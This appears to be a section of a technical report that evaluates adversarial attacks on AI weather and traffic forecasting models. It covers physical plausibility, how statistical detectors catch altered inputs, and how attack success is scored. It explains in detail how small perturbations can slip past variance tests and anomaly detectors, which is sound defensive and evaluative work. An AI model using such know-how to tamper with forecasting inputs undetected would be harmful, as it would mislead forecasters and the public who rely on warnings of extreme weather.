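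### Fewer variables or consistent ones?

Arif and colleagues regard changing few variables as a form of stealth, because it leaves fewer discrepancies to observe. In one demonstration, WAAPO alters only the air temperature two metres above the ground. They present it as a success that the attack worked without changing surface wind or surface pressure, which they describe as correlated with that temperature.

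Under a physical check, the same mismatch would be evidence of tampering. *PhysXAI* (2026), a proposed method for diagnosing forecasts that break physical laws, trains a network on pairs of consistent and deliberately damaged weather states. The damage includes changing temperature without adjusting the heights to match, changing humidity without adjusting the temperature, and rotating the winds away from the direction the pressure field implies. Each training violation exceeds a set threshold, so the network might miss subtler ones.

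A change to the temperature at two metres is relatively easy to justify physically, since a thin layer of air near the ground can warm or cool without much change above it. WAAPO's change is harder to justify because of its size. In the patch over South America, the typical change appears to be around 12 K, if the earlier estimate is right. In a standard atmosphere, the air 1.5 km up is about 10 K colder than the air at the surface. By this reference's own calculation, warming only the surface by 12 K raises the difference to about 22 K, or 14.5 K per kilometre. Air starts to overturn once the temperature falls by more than about 9.8 K per kilometre. Hot ground can produce a steeper drop in the lowest few metres, but not through 1.5 km of atmosphere.

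Arif and colleagues describe their perturbations as "physically realistic", but their two penalties, on extreme values and on abrupt transitions, apply to each variable separately. An observer who looks at one map at a time may well miss the attack, though software that compares maps of different variables would be more likely to detect it. An attacker working through instruments might also be unable to change temperature alone. Assimilation systems use the relations between variables, so a false temperature reading would normally shift the pressure and wind in the analysis too.

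FABLE avoids conflicts between variables by attacking models that take only one. A temperature model receives no wind or pressure data that could contradict the altered temperatures, though a forecasting centre would have both. Deng and colleagues leave multivariate attacks to future work and call consistency across correlated variables "a key challenge".

### Real data are out of balance too

Imgrund and colleagues impose no strict relations between variables. They accept that physical inconsistencies could reveal a perturbation, but note that measurement error causes natural observations to break these relations too.

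Evidence from reanalysis supports checks for hydrostatic balance, provided they allow some tolerance. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) notes that, over the first ten days, deterministic AI forecasts are at least as close to hydrostatic balance between 850 and 500 hPa as ERA5 is. ERA5 itself must therefore depart from exact balance, at least by this calculation. A check that required exact balance would reject ordinary data, so the tolerance should be based on the imbalance that ordinary analyses contain.

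The reply works much better for small perturbations than for large ones. With the same made-up background error as before, the full budget of Imgrund and colleagues allows a typical change of 0.07 K. In a layer more than four kilometres thick, that would create a mismatch of about one metre, compared with 78 m for the 5 K example (this reference's own calculation). A one-metre mismatch could easily be indistinguishable from natural errors at a single grid point. It would be better to measure the mismatch than to assume its size, and the calculation needs only the altered fields. FourCastNet's inputs include temperature and height at both 850 and 500 hPa, so Arif and colleagues could have made at least a rough version of this check.

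A forecast that looks physically consistent is weak evidence that the input was too. When Imgrund and colleagues shifted the predicted track of Hurricane Katrina, they optimised only wind speed, yet the predicted low-pressure centre moved as well. GenCast learned from data that strong winds and low pressure occur together in a hurricane, so it can produce a coherent storm from a slightly incoherent starting state.

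*Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2026) also uses physics to choose where to perturb the input to Aurora, Microsoft's weather model. It selects places where small differences in the atmosphere grow quickly. This growth is a physical reason for a small change to have a large effect, but choosing locations this way doesn't make the altered temperature, wind and pressure consistent with one another.

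### Three tests of plausibility

Ueyama and colleagues devised three tests of physical plausibility. They applied these tests to their own perturbations and to those of the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, which was restricted to the same variables and time. Ueyama and colleagues' method uses GenCast, which refines each state from random noise over 20 steps, and steers this refinement towards states that lead to less rain twelve hours later. The guidance scale sets how strongly the method steers.

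The test by altitude measures the L2 norm of the perturbation at each pressure level. Heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle troposphere, so Ueyama and colleagues consider changes there more plausible. The rival attack makes its largest changes at upper levels, while the guided perturbations concentrate lower down, with temperature changes near the surface and wind changes at middle levels. The guided perturbations are also smaller and leave more grid points almost unchanged.

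This is useful evidence about whether a perturbation acts through the processes that make rain, but the altitude of a change doesn't determine whether it preserves hydrostatic balance. Both methods change temperature and wind but not the heights of pressure levels, so the altered temperatures no longer match the heights unless warming at some levels cancels cooling at others. None of the three tests measures this mismatch.

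In another test, Ueyama and colleagues record GenCast's internal representation of the weather at each refinement step and compare it with the one GenCast forms when given reanalysis data. Under the rival attack, the representation comes close to the reanalysis one around steps 13 and 14, then moves sharply away, both inside and outside the target region. Under the guided perturbations, it stays closer, and outside the target region it is almost indistinguishable from that of the unaltered forecast. Inside the region, the deviation grows with the guidance scale.

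GenCast is used both to generate the favoured perturbations and to judge them, which weakens the evidence. Steering GenCast's own sampling will tend to produce states that GenCast represents as normal, whether or not the atmosphere could produce them. The comparison with the reanalysis is also biased against effective attacks. The reanalysis describes a situation that led to extreme rain, so even a physically possible intervention that prevented the rain should move the state away from it. The rival attack removes 95% of the rain in the target region and the strongest guided version removes 85%, and this difference may account for some of the gap between them in the comparison.

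For the transfer test, Ueyama and colleagues add the perturbations designed for GenCast to the input of GraphCast, which has a different architecture. They reason that a perturbation that works on only one model exploits a quirk of that model. In the three cases mapped in the main text, both methods reduce rain in India and Brazil, while in Japan the guided method partially reduces it and the rival attack has too little effect. An appendix gives averages calculated in the same way as the main results. The last column below is this reference's own calculation.

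| Perturbation | Rain removed in GenCast | Rain removed in GraphCast | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack of Imgrund and colleagues | 94.9% | 47.7% | 50% |
| Guided, scale 1,000 | 31.4% | 15.2% | 48% |
| Guided, scale 2,500 | 54.1% | 29.7% | 55% |
| Guided, scale 5,000 | 72.0% | 43.4% | 60% |
| Guided, scale 7,500 | 80.3% | 51.2% | 64% |
| Guided, scale 10,000 | 84.8% | 56.1% | 66% |

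At high guidance scales, the guided perturbations transfer better than the supposedly implausible attack. But that attack still removes almost half the rain in GraphCast, and it keeps slightly more of its effect than the weakest guided version. The transfer results also conflict with the test of internal representations, where a larger guidance scale took the state further from the reanalysis, which should mean it is less plausible. Larger scales transfer best, which should mean the opposite, so the two tests can't both be ranking these perturbations by physical plausibility. Transfer is also weaker evidence here than it would be between unrelated models, since two models trained on similar reanalysis data may share mistakes.

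A physics-based weather model would be a more independent test, but Ueyama and colleagues didn't run one. They explain that such models need balanced starting conditions, and that an unbalanced perturbation may die away soon after the forecast begins. The setup would take work, but rapid decay would itself be informative, because it would suggest that the real atmosphere wouldn't respond as GenCast does.

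### Vehicles and traffic

Physical limits are easier to state for a single moving vehicle. In this reference's own example, a sensor records a car's position ten times a second while the car travels at a steady 15 metres per second, and an attacker moves one recorded position forward by 10 cm. The record now shows the car at 16 metres per second, then at 14, then at 15 again. The drop from 16 to 14 in a tenth of a second means braking at 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres allow. Shifting the whole track sideways by a metre leaves every speed and acceleration unchanged. A limit on acceleration would therefore rule out the 10 cm change but allow the one-metre shift, even though the shift might put the car outside its lane.

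Checking a vehicle's track against speed and acceleration limits requires only the vehicle's own record, whereas checking atmospheric data against balance relations requires several fields, and those relations hold only approximately. A physically possible track is also easier for an attacker to produce than physically possible weather, because an attacker who drives the car can follow any track within the limits. However, a positioning system can easily be wrong by 10 cm, so an evaluator has to smooth the track or allow some tolerance.

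For road sensor data, *LogiC-Diff* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a single channel, such as changing the speed reading but not the vehicle count, from coordinated changes to all channels. In an example constructed for this report, 1,800 vehicles an hour pass at 60 miles per hour, which means there are 30 vehicles on each mile of road. Changing the speed to 20 miles per hour without changing the count implies 90 vehicles per mile. If the sensor also measures how much of the time a vehicle is above it, that reading would be inconsistent with the false speed unless the attacker altered it too.

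An attack can take physics into account without becoming weaker. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) compares what it calls a "physics-aware" attack with a baseline attack limited only by a norm, using five models and three benchmarks. The physics-aware attack was stronger, although it also ran for 40 steps rather than 30. It defeated models hardened against the norm-limited attack. The paper concludes that an attacker's advantage comes more from "physical reach and observation" than from computing power or access to the model.

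## Can a defender tell the altered input from an ordinary one?

Deng and colleagues justify both closeness and statistical realism as ways to escape detection, but measure both by comparing the altered input with the original. A defender receives only the altered input, so can't make that comparison, but can check the input against the latest forecast, neighbouring instruments or past weather. An input close to the original could fail one of these checks, while a genuine weather map from another day might pass several despite being far from the original.

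An evaluator can test detectability directly by measuring a detector's detection rate, the share of altered inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs it flags. The detection rate means little on its own, because a detector that flags every input has a perfect one.

### The checks that observations already go through

Software that screens observations compares each reading with earlier ones from the same instrument, with neighbouring readings, and with the best available estimate, such as the short-range forecast. A range check also rejects values that are impossible or very unlikely for the place and season. Imgrund and colleagues describe these checks as hand-crafted rules for natural noise and errors, and consider them insufficient against small changes designed to do damage.

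The comparison with the forecast has to be fairly loose. With the typical errors from the earlier one-point example, the forecast and the thermometer normally differ by about √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 °C. If a centre set its limit at three times that difference (a made-up figure), it would accept any reading within 6.7 °C of the forecast (this reference's own calculation). A much tighter limit would reject good readings whenever the forecast was wrong, which is when the centre needs them most.

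A recent case in Paris shows how the checks complement one another. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026, readings from the weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped by 4 °C and 5 °C, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Polymarket, a prediction market, used the station to settle bets on the day's highest temperature. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one user won $21,398 by betting on 22 °C on 15 April. A range check would be unlikely to flag 22 °C in Paris in April. But the reading had risen suddenly and was higher than any other in the city, so it was suspicious in both time and space. France's weather service told DL News that it had filed a complaint based on sensor data and physical findings on an instrument.

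The suspected tampering was crude. It was aimed at a bet and didn't require fooling a forecasting model. *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* (2026), an opinion article in MIT Technology Review by four weather and climate specialists, notes that human monitoring or existing statistical methods can usually catch tampering with a single station. The specialists worry more about small, coordinated changes at many stations, each plausible on its own. Comparing neighbouring stations does little to detect these changes, because a shift common to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. Pooling the readings helps, provided the defender has an independent reference. If 100 thermometers have independent errors of 1 °C, a shared shift of 0.5 °C is half the error of each thermometer but five times the error of their average (this reference's own calculation).

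None of the weather attacks described so far has had to pass these checks, because the researchers altered gridded fields, which assimilation produces after quality control. Imgrund and colleagues allow only changes so small that a check on single readings would probably miss them. FABLE's cap of about 53 K permits some changes that even a simple range check could catch.

### A test for extra noise

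Imgrund and colleagues looked for a stronger check than routine quality control and chose a chi-square test for variance. They treat the perturbation as independent random noise, which, as in the earlier budget calculation, raises the variance of the error in the analysis from σ² to σ² + ε². A defender who knows σ² can take the errors e₁ to eₙ at n places and variables and calculate

(e₁² + … + eₙ²) / σ².

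If there is no attack and the errors are independent and normally distributed, this sum has a chi-square distribution with an average of n. The defender chooses a threshold based on the false-alarm rate they will accept, and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds it.

Imgrund and colleagues favour the defender by assuming that σ² is constant and perfectly known, and by counting only the background error, which makes the natural noise smaller and the attack easier to detect. For each target, they estimate the least noise that produces an extreme forecast, then calculate the chance that the test detects it. They compare their attack with AdvDM, designed to stop image generators from imitating artists, and DP-Attacker, which targets models that control robots.

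| Method | Wind speed | Temperature | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The older methods do badly because they need more noise to reach the same extreme forecast. Where a method needs more noise than the budget allows, Imgrund and colleagues extrapolate, so some of the detected attacks exceed that budget. The test responds only to the amount of noise, so two perturbations with the same variance get the same detection rate, whatever they look like on a map. The table effectively converts each method's closeness into a probability, so it can't independently show whether closeness is a good stand-in for detectability.

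### How sensitive is the test?

The paper gives neither the false-alarm rate nor the number of values in the test, and Imgrund and colleagues' presentation slides repeat the detection rates without them. The detection rate depends heavily on both. The average noise increase needed for extreme wind or heat is about 0.08%, which raises the variance by 1.0008² − 1, or 0.16%. With n independent values, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of √(2/n). If the defender uses one value for each of the 65,160 grid points, the standard error is 0.55%, so the increase in variance is only 0.3 standard errors. With all five million values in a weather state, the standard error falls to 0.063%, and the same increase is 2.5 standard errors. The table gives the resulting chance of detection (all of these figures are this reference's own calculations).

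| False-alarm rate | 65,160 independent values | 5 million independent values |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 29% |

The same attack can look almost invisible or fairly conspicuous, depending on two settings that the paper omits. Even at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a centre that runs two forecasts a day would get about seven false alarms a year, and at 5% it would get about 37.

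The published detection rates give some hints about the test's settings. A test of this kind flags attacks at least as often as clean data, so the 0.20% detection rate for precipitation means the false-alarm rate was at most 0.20%. Precipitation attacks need a noise increase of just under 0.05%. If every target needed exactly the average noise, the published rates would fit a test on about 5.5 million values with a false-alarm rate of about three in a million (this reference's own estimate). A weather state has close to that many values. Such a low false-alarm rate would make the test extremely strict, and allowing a rate of 1% would raise the detection rate for wind and temperature from 3% to about 60%. This reconstruction is rough, because a few targets that need far more noise than the rest could produce similar averages with a smaller sample.

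The table also helps clarify the ambiguous wording of the budget. On average, DP-Attacker reaches the temperature threshold with less than the maximum budget of 0.25%. If 0.25% were the size of the perturbation itself, the variance would rise by about six parts in a million, far too little to explain a detection rate of 46%. This reference therefore infers that the percentages almost certainly describe the increase in total noise.

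The weakest assumption in these calculations is that the errors are independent. If the short-range forecast is too warm over Berlin, it is probably too warm over Potsdam, and errors at neighbouring pressure levels are also related. Correlated values carry less information about the variance than independent ones. If the errors came in blocks of 100 identical values, five million values would carry only as much information as 50,000 independent ones, and the attack's effect would drop from 2.5 standard errors to about 0.25 (this reference's own calculation). The left-hand column of the table may therefore be closer to the truth than the right-hand one.

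The defender also has to know the normal noise level very precisely. Imgrund and colleagues point out that real error variances are neither constant nor accurately known. If the natural noise level varied by just 1% from day to day (a made-up figure), the defender couldn't tell a rise of 0.08% from that variation, however many values they had. This is a better argument against the test than the 3% detection rate, because it doesn't depend on the missing settings.

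### Looking for a pattern

An attacker calculates the perturbation to have a particular effect on the forecast, so its values are related to one another. The chi-square test ignores these relationships and treats the perturbation as if it were random noise, so shuffling all the errors around the globe would leave the result unchanged.

A defender could instead test large-scale and fine-scale errors separately. Natural forecast errors tend to be smooth, with relatively little variance in the fine detail. Suppose that fine detail accounts for 1% of the natural variance and for half of 65,160 independent components. If an attack adds 0.16% to the total variance, all of it in the fine detail, the variance there rises by 16%. The standard error for that half is about 0.8%, so the increase is 20 standard errors, compared with 0.3 when testing the total variance (this reference's own calculation,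 with made-up proportions). An attacker who knows about the test can remove this advantage by making the perturbation as smooth as the natural errors, though this restriction may weaken the attack.

A defender who can guess the pattern of the perturbation can detect it more easily still. The defender multiplies each error by the corresponding value in the suspected pattern and adds up the products. Natural errors mostly cancel in this sum, while the contributions from a matching perturbation accumulate. With the perturbation of about 0.04σ calculated earlier, a perfect match over 65,160 points would produce a signal of 0.04 × √65,160 ≈ 10 standard errors. A guess with a correlation of only 0.5 to the real perturbation would still give about 5 (this reference's own calculation).

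The defender could plausibly guess the alteration to some extent, because they also have the forecasting model and can calculate which input changes would affect, say, the wind over London. They don't know the attacker's target, but with an overall false-alarm rate of 1%, trying 3,000 combinations of city and variable would raise the alarm threshold only to about 4.5 standard errors. Small mistakes about the natural noise level matter much less here than in the variance test. It is less clear how well the guesses would match the actual alteration, since the attack takes 50 optimisation steps and GenCast's randomness affects each one. Imgrund and colleagues didn't try this kind of test, so their results don't rule it out.

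Both of these tests, like the chi-square test, require the errors themselves, which can't be computed because no one knows the true state of the atmosphere. The natural substitute is the difference between the analysis and a short-range forecast, which Imgrund and colleagues use to estimate the background error. But their attacker alters two successive states. If the defender's forecast starts from the first altered state, the forecast may already contain part of the attack, and the difference will then partly conceal the attack.

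### Three detectors against FABLE

Deng and colleagues tested detection using data instead of a noise model. They calculated statistics of the large-scale and fine-scale components of altered ERA5 temperature inputs, then ran three general-purpose anomaly detectors on those statistics. The first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns of variation in a dataset and flags inputs that don't fit them. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags inputs that are separated from the rest after only a few splits. Local Outlier Factor (LOF) flags inputs that have fewer close neighbours than the inputs around them do.

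Deng and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are altered, and recall, or the detection rate. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a lower score means a stealthier attack. FABLE scores 0.12 with PCA, 0.77 with Isolation Forest and 0.58 with LOF. ALA comes closest overall, with 0.16, 0.78 and 0.62. Deng and colleagues say FABLE consistently has the lowest detection performance, although it ties with STPGD under Isolation Forest. They also conclude that detecting such attacks takes a more sophisticated method like Isolation Forest.

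The F1 scores hide how many clean inputs the detectors flag. Precision and recall are enough to work this out if the numbers of clean and altered inputs are equal:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

For FABLE, Isolation Forest catches 95% of the altered inputs but also flags about half of the clean ones. Its precision is 0.65, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.95 × 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.51. The same calculation gives about 30% for LOF and 3% to 4% for PCA (this reference's own calculations).

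Deng and colleagues don't state the ratio of altered to clean inputs, but their figures imply that it was at most about two to one, unless each clean sample was counted several times. The test data contain 60 clean samples, from which they made 3,000 altered ones. If they had compared all 3,000 with only those 60, Isolation Forest's false-alarm rate would have to be above 100%.

With equal numbers of altered and ordinary inputs, a detector that flags every input has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Isolation Forest's F1 score of 0.77 is only moderately better, and LOF's 0.58 is worse. Isolation Forest does detect some difference, since it flags 95% of altered inputs and 51% of ordinary ones, but it raises too many false alarms for a forecasting centre to use. If one input in a thousand were altered, only about one alarm in 540 would be correct (this reference's own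 calculation).

Comparing attacks under the same detector is fairer because the false-alarm rate stays nearly constant across attacks. The table lists the detection rates beside the measures of closeness and statistical realism that Deng and colleagues report for the same data. Their spatial measure is the average change in Moran's I, a standard measure of how similar values are at nearby locations. Their temporal measure is the average change in the correlation between each location's values at different times.

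| Attack | Closeness | Spatial change | Temporal change | Found by PCA | Found by Isolation Forest | Found by LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.0087 | 0.0018 | 0.0289 | 7% | 95% | 53% |
| ALA | 0.0207 | 0.0019 | 0.0738 | 9% | 97% | 58% |
| TAAOWPF | 0.0210 | 0.0019 | 0.0790 | 12% | 98% | 60% |
| STPGD | 0.0226 | 0.0023 | 0.0597 | 14% | 94% | 62% |
| FGSM | 0.1000 | 0.0083 | 0.1745 | 36% | 100% | 94% |
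| Random noise | 0.1709 | 0.0435 | 0.2253 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Closeness ranks the six attacks in exactly the same order as PCA and LOF do, and the spatial measure gives the same order apart from a tie. The temporal measure ranks STPGD second, but PCA and LOF detect it more often than any other multi-step attack. Isolation Forest detects it the least often of the six attacks.

Closeness matches the order of the detection rates better than their sizes, though. FABLE's closeness score is less than half of ALA's, but its detection rate is only slightly lower, at 53% rather than 58% with LOF and 7% rather than 9% with PCA. Much of the agreement in order comes from FGSM and random noise, which are so crude that almost any measure would rank them last. Results from six attacks on one variable can't establish that closeness predicts detection in general, least of all for data with several variables,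 where a detector could also check the physical relations between them.

Results like these can show that an attack is detectable, but not that it is undetectable. The gap between a detector's detection rate and its false-alarm rate cannot exceed the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much the distributions of altered and clean inputs differ. With sets of equal size, Isolation Forest's gap of 44 percentage points means that this distance is at least 0.44 for FABLE's inputs. PCA's gap of about 3 points on the same inputs therefore reflects a limitation of that detector at that threshold.

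### Is detection a lost cause?

Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is "not a viable approach" to defending weather forecasts. They argue that even an ideal defender would usually miss the attack, and that a real one would also face false alarms. The talk slides have the milder wording "Detection is non-trivial". In the paper, they acknowledge that checks for physical inconsistencies, anomaly detection or more powerful statistical tests might work better, but warn that extreme weather is anomalous by definition. A detector that flags unusual states may therefore raise false alarms just when an accurate forecast matters most.

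The experiment better supports the milder conclusion that a defender can't rely on total variance, especially when the natural noise level fluctuates. It provides little evidence about tests that use spatial patterns. The result also applies to the smallest perturbations that fabricate an extreme event, whereas Imgrund and colleagues allowed noise increases of up to 0.25% when they hid real events such as Hurricane Katrina. At that limit, the perturbation would amount to 0.9 standard errors with 65,160 independent values and nearly 8 with five million (this reference's own calculation).

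Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026), in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, are more optimistic about monitoring. They wrote this white paper at the technology company Eviden for ECMWF, as part of the European Union's Destination Earth initiative. They refer to the attack's "claimed ability to bypass monitoring" and argue that monitoring restricts attackers even if some perturbations get through. They note that no one has observed such an attack on a weather model outside theoretical settings. They recommend looking for outliers and distribution shifts in the data, and checking physical plausibility globally, against earlier states, and locally, against other stations.

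The white paper doesn't test these recommendations, and some of them look too weak for this attack. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A 0.08% increase in normally distributed noise opens a gap of about 0.0002. With five million independent errors and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a gap must reach about 0.0006 for the test to flag it (this reference's own calculation). The test is less sensitive here than the chi-square test, and it also ignores location. Monitoring may limit what attackers can do, as Mahendran and colleagues argue, but a centre would have to choose tests that can detect this kind of perturbation.

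They also suggest running several forecasting models, since an attacker would then have to deceive all or most of them with the same perturbation. The earlier transfer test gives this some support, because the attack by Imgrund and colleagues kept only half of its effect on rainfall when transferred to GraphCast. A defender could look more closely when the models disagree widely, although models also disagree about ordinary weather.

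Imgrund and colleagues consider a similar safeguard, in which a traditional physics-based model checks every forecast of extreme weather, but reject it as insufficient. A centre that runs the check only when the AI model predicts an extreme event won't run it when an attacker has hidden one. A conflict between the two forecasts wouldn't prove tampering either, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than physics-based ones. These objections are convincing against selective checking and treating disagreement as proof, but weaker against running both models every time and inspecting the data when they disagree.

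*The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* points out that careful checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule, so any such inspection has to be quick. In Paris, members of a French climate association noticed the odd readings by chance. A defender could gain some sensitivity by combining evidence over time, since an attacker may have to keep altering the data until someone acts on the forecast. But this would be far too slow for the variance test. At 0.3 standard errors per analysis and two independent analyses a day, the defender would need more than 50 days to accumulate 3 standard errors (this reference's own calculation), while the false forecast in these experiments is for two days ahead.

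## Did the forecast reach the value the attacker wanted?

In-target faithfulness concerns the forecast made from the altered input, while closeness, plausibility and detectability concern the input itself. Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the evaluator counts as success. Suppose a model forecasts 20 °C for a city, an attack raises the forecast to 26 °C, and the actual temperature turns out to be 22 °C. The attack worked if success means a larger error, because the error grew from 2 °C to 4 °C. It also worked if success means a forecast above 25 °C. But if the attacker wanted 30 °C, the attack moved the forecast only 60% of the way. If the attack had raised the forecast only to 24 °C, the error would have stayed at 2 °C even though the forecast moved by 4 °C.

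### Success as a larger error

Liu and colleagues score their untargeted traffic attack by the forecast's average error against the speeds that later occurred and by the average distance between the attacked forecast and the original. In the Bay Area data, the attack moves the forecast by 5.16 and raises the error from 1.98 to 6.13. In Los Angeles, it moves the forecast by 2.65 but raises the error by only 1.37, from 6.35 to 7.72. About half of that movement added no net error (this reference's own calculation). The Los Angeles forecasts were already poor, so changing them often brought a value closer to the truth.

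Percentage losses also depend on which error is the denominator. Liu and colleagues report a 67.79% loss of performance in the Bay Area, which is the increase in error divided by the error under attack. The more usual calculation divides the increase by the original error, which gives about 211%.

The attacker doesn't know the true speeds in advance, so the attack uses the substitute described earlier, the model's own forecast plus a little random noise. The noise is meant to vary the direction of the attack, but it also lets the attack start. Before the attack begins, the attacked and original forecasts are identical, so the distance between them is zero and its slope gives no starting direction.

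An attacker seems able to increase the error almost as much without knowing the future. When Liu and colleagues gave the attack the true future speeds, the error grew to 3.19 times its original size, compared with 3.11 times without them (this reference's own calculation). The comparison is rough, because they retrained the model for the version that used the true speeds.

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, call the missing future the "temporal gap". They considered substituting the latest reading, but preferred an "opposite state". If a road's latest speed is below the dataset's middle value, its opposite state is the highest speed on record, and otherwise it is the lowest. The attack pulls every forecast towards this opposite state. The attack is calculated like a targeted one, but the attacker doesn't need the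 forecast to reach the opposite state.

The attack alters a single sensor, chosen by counting how many sensors the change would affect. A sensor counts as affected if its forecast is wrong by more than 5 km/h. This includes sensors whose forecasts would have been that wrong anyway, so the count for unaltered data must be subtracted to measure the attack's effect.

For weather, the attacker may not know the input either. Imgrund and colleagues note that the two starting states don't exist yet when the attacker has to calculate the perturbation, and suggest predicting them from the two preceding states. A realistic test would calculate the perturbation from those predicted states and score it on the real ones.

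### Success as landing in a range

Heinrich and colleagues measure how far a forecast lies outside the range an attacker has chosen. They take each value's distance to the nearest limit of the range, or zero if the value is inside it. The score is the root-mean-square of these distances. For example, if the range is 0.5 to 0.7, forecasts of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have distances of 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the score is about 0.08.

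They then compare this distance with and without the attack:

deformation robustness = exp(1 − D₀ / D₁), capped at 1,

where D₀ is the distance of the original forecast from the attacker's goal and D₁ is the distance of the attacked forecast. The same formula works for a single target forecast, with the ordinary root-mean-square distance. A score of 1 means that the attack made no progress. Halving the distance gives 0.37, and cutting it to a quarter gives 0.05.

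Heinrich and colleagues attacked two wind-power models, changing the input wind speeds by at most about 0.5 metres per second. The first model forecasts the output of single wind farms. Its scores were between 0.87 and 0.91 for four target forecasts (rising, falling, constant and zigzag), so the attacks moved its forecasts only about 9% to 12% of the way to the target. These percentages are this report's own conversion and are approximate because the scores are averages. The second model forecasts output for the whole of Germany from weather maps and was much easier to steer. Its score was 0.04 when the attacker wanted output between 50% and 75% of capacity.

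The German model's score was 0.59 when the attacker wanted output below 25%, which makes this range look much harder to reach, but the formula may be part of the reason. If the original forecast is already in the range, D₀ is zero and the score is automatically 1, as if the model had resisted the attack. Wind output is often low, so this probably happened many times. An evaluator should leave such cases out.

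Because a failed attack can still do harm, Heinrich and colleagues add a second score, which applies a similar formula to the error between the forecast and the power actually produced. For the low range, that score was only 0.12, so the forecasts became much less accurate even when they missed the range.

### Fabricated extremes

Imgrund and colleagues set a threshold with no upper limit. For each variable, they estimate the normal value for every place and day of the year, then find the largest departure from normal in each year. They take the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima at each grid point and average the results over the globe.

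The result is a single threshold per variable for the whole world. The same departure from normal temperature therefore counts as extreme both in Singapore, where temperatures barely vary, and in Siberia, where they vary widely. A threshold for each location would better match what local forecasters consider extreme. The reported shifts also appear to be measured from the unaltered forecast, whereas the threshold is measured from normal, so a smaller shift would be enough to reach it on a day that is already unusually warm.

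They picked 100 sites at random from the 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random date in 2022 for each. At every site, they tried to fabricate forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain two days ahead. The table gives averages over the sites, with noise again measured as the increase in total noise.

| Variable | Extra noise needed to reach the threshold | Shift at the full budget of 0.25% |
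|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm |

These are very large effects. The wind figure is an increase in the 12-hour average, and Imgrund and colleagues compare it to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. But an average shift above the threshold doesn't show how many of the 100 attacks succeeded, since a few very large shifts could make up for many small ones. Imgrund and colleagues report that attacks needed less than the full budget on average, even at the hardest latitudes to attack. The share of sites above the threshold at each noise level would be more informative.

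GenCast's randomness also affects the scoring. Imgrund and colleagues use the median of five runs, so an attack succeeds only if at least three runs pass the threshold. If each run had a 60% chance of passing, the median would pass 68% of the time (this reference's calculation). Natural variation is unlikely to explain a shift of 30 metres per second, but it could decide cases close to the threshold. Forecasters use GenCast's repeated runs to estimate probabilities, so it would help to know what share of runs predicted the extreme event with and without the attack.

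The same randomness also complicates the search for a perturbation. Tracing the effect of an input change through all 40 of GenCast's refinement steps takes too much computing power, so Imgrund and colleagues use a two-step approximation. With a simpler one-step version, the attack kept only 59% of its effect on wind and 34% of its effect on rain. A weak result against GenCast may therefore reflect a poor approximation rather than a robust model.

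An attacker who wants to hide an event needs a forecast that looks ordinary as well as one that passes a threshold. In the test on the European heat wave of 2006, the attack pushed the predicted temperature down as far as it could. The heat wave disappeared, but the forecast showed 5 °C to 10 °C around the North Sea in summer, which might attract attention. Imgrund and colleagues suggest setting a target temperature instead. A range of ordinary summer temperatures would also work, and Heinrich and colleagues' distance would then penalise forecasts that were too cold as well as too hot.

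The attack on Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, produced a more believable result. The altered forecast had no rain in the target region, and the earlier steps showed the storm dropping all its rain over the ocean. In both cases the evidence is a pair of maps, with no score for how well the attack hid the event.

### FABLE's targets

FABLE has the strictest definition of success, because the attacker specifies every value in advance. Deng and colleagues define the in-target absolute error as

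In-AE = sum of |attacked forecast − adversarial target| over the chosen places and times.

Zero means that the forecast matches the target exactly. To build a target, they start with the original forecast, pick a location, and choose the fifth or sixth of the twelve forecast steps for the largest change. The size of the change depends on the variable:

- For temperature, they add 9 to 10 K if the original forecast is below the dataset's median, and subtract 9 to 10 K otherwise.
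- For precipitation, they swap ordinary and extreme values. A forecast below the 95th percentile gets a target between that percentile and the highest value in the data. A forecast at or above it gets a target between the lowest value and the 25th percentile, which are both zero.

The change is spread over time because a sudden jump at one step would look odd. The change k steps from the peak is the peak change multiplied by exp(−k²/σ²), where σ sets the width. For example, if σ were two steps, a peak change of 9.5 K would shrink to 3.5 K two steps away. The eight neighbouring cells also get smaller changes, so each ERA5 target covers 9 × 12 = 108 values.

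The scores below are in standardised units, and lower means closer to the target.

| Method | NLDAS temperature | NLDAS precipitation | ERA5 temperature | ERA5 sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALA | 0.36 | 63.04 | 0.63 | 1.52 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.41 | 62.97 | 0.69 | 1.62 |
| FABLE | 0.37 | 69.37 | 3.05 | 3.87 |
| STPGD | 0.42 | 64.24 | 6.09 | 7.78 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 70.76 | 21.25 | 35.47 |
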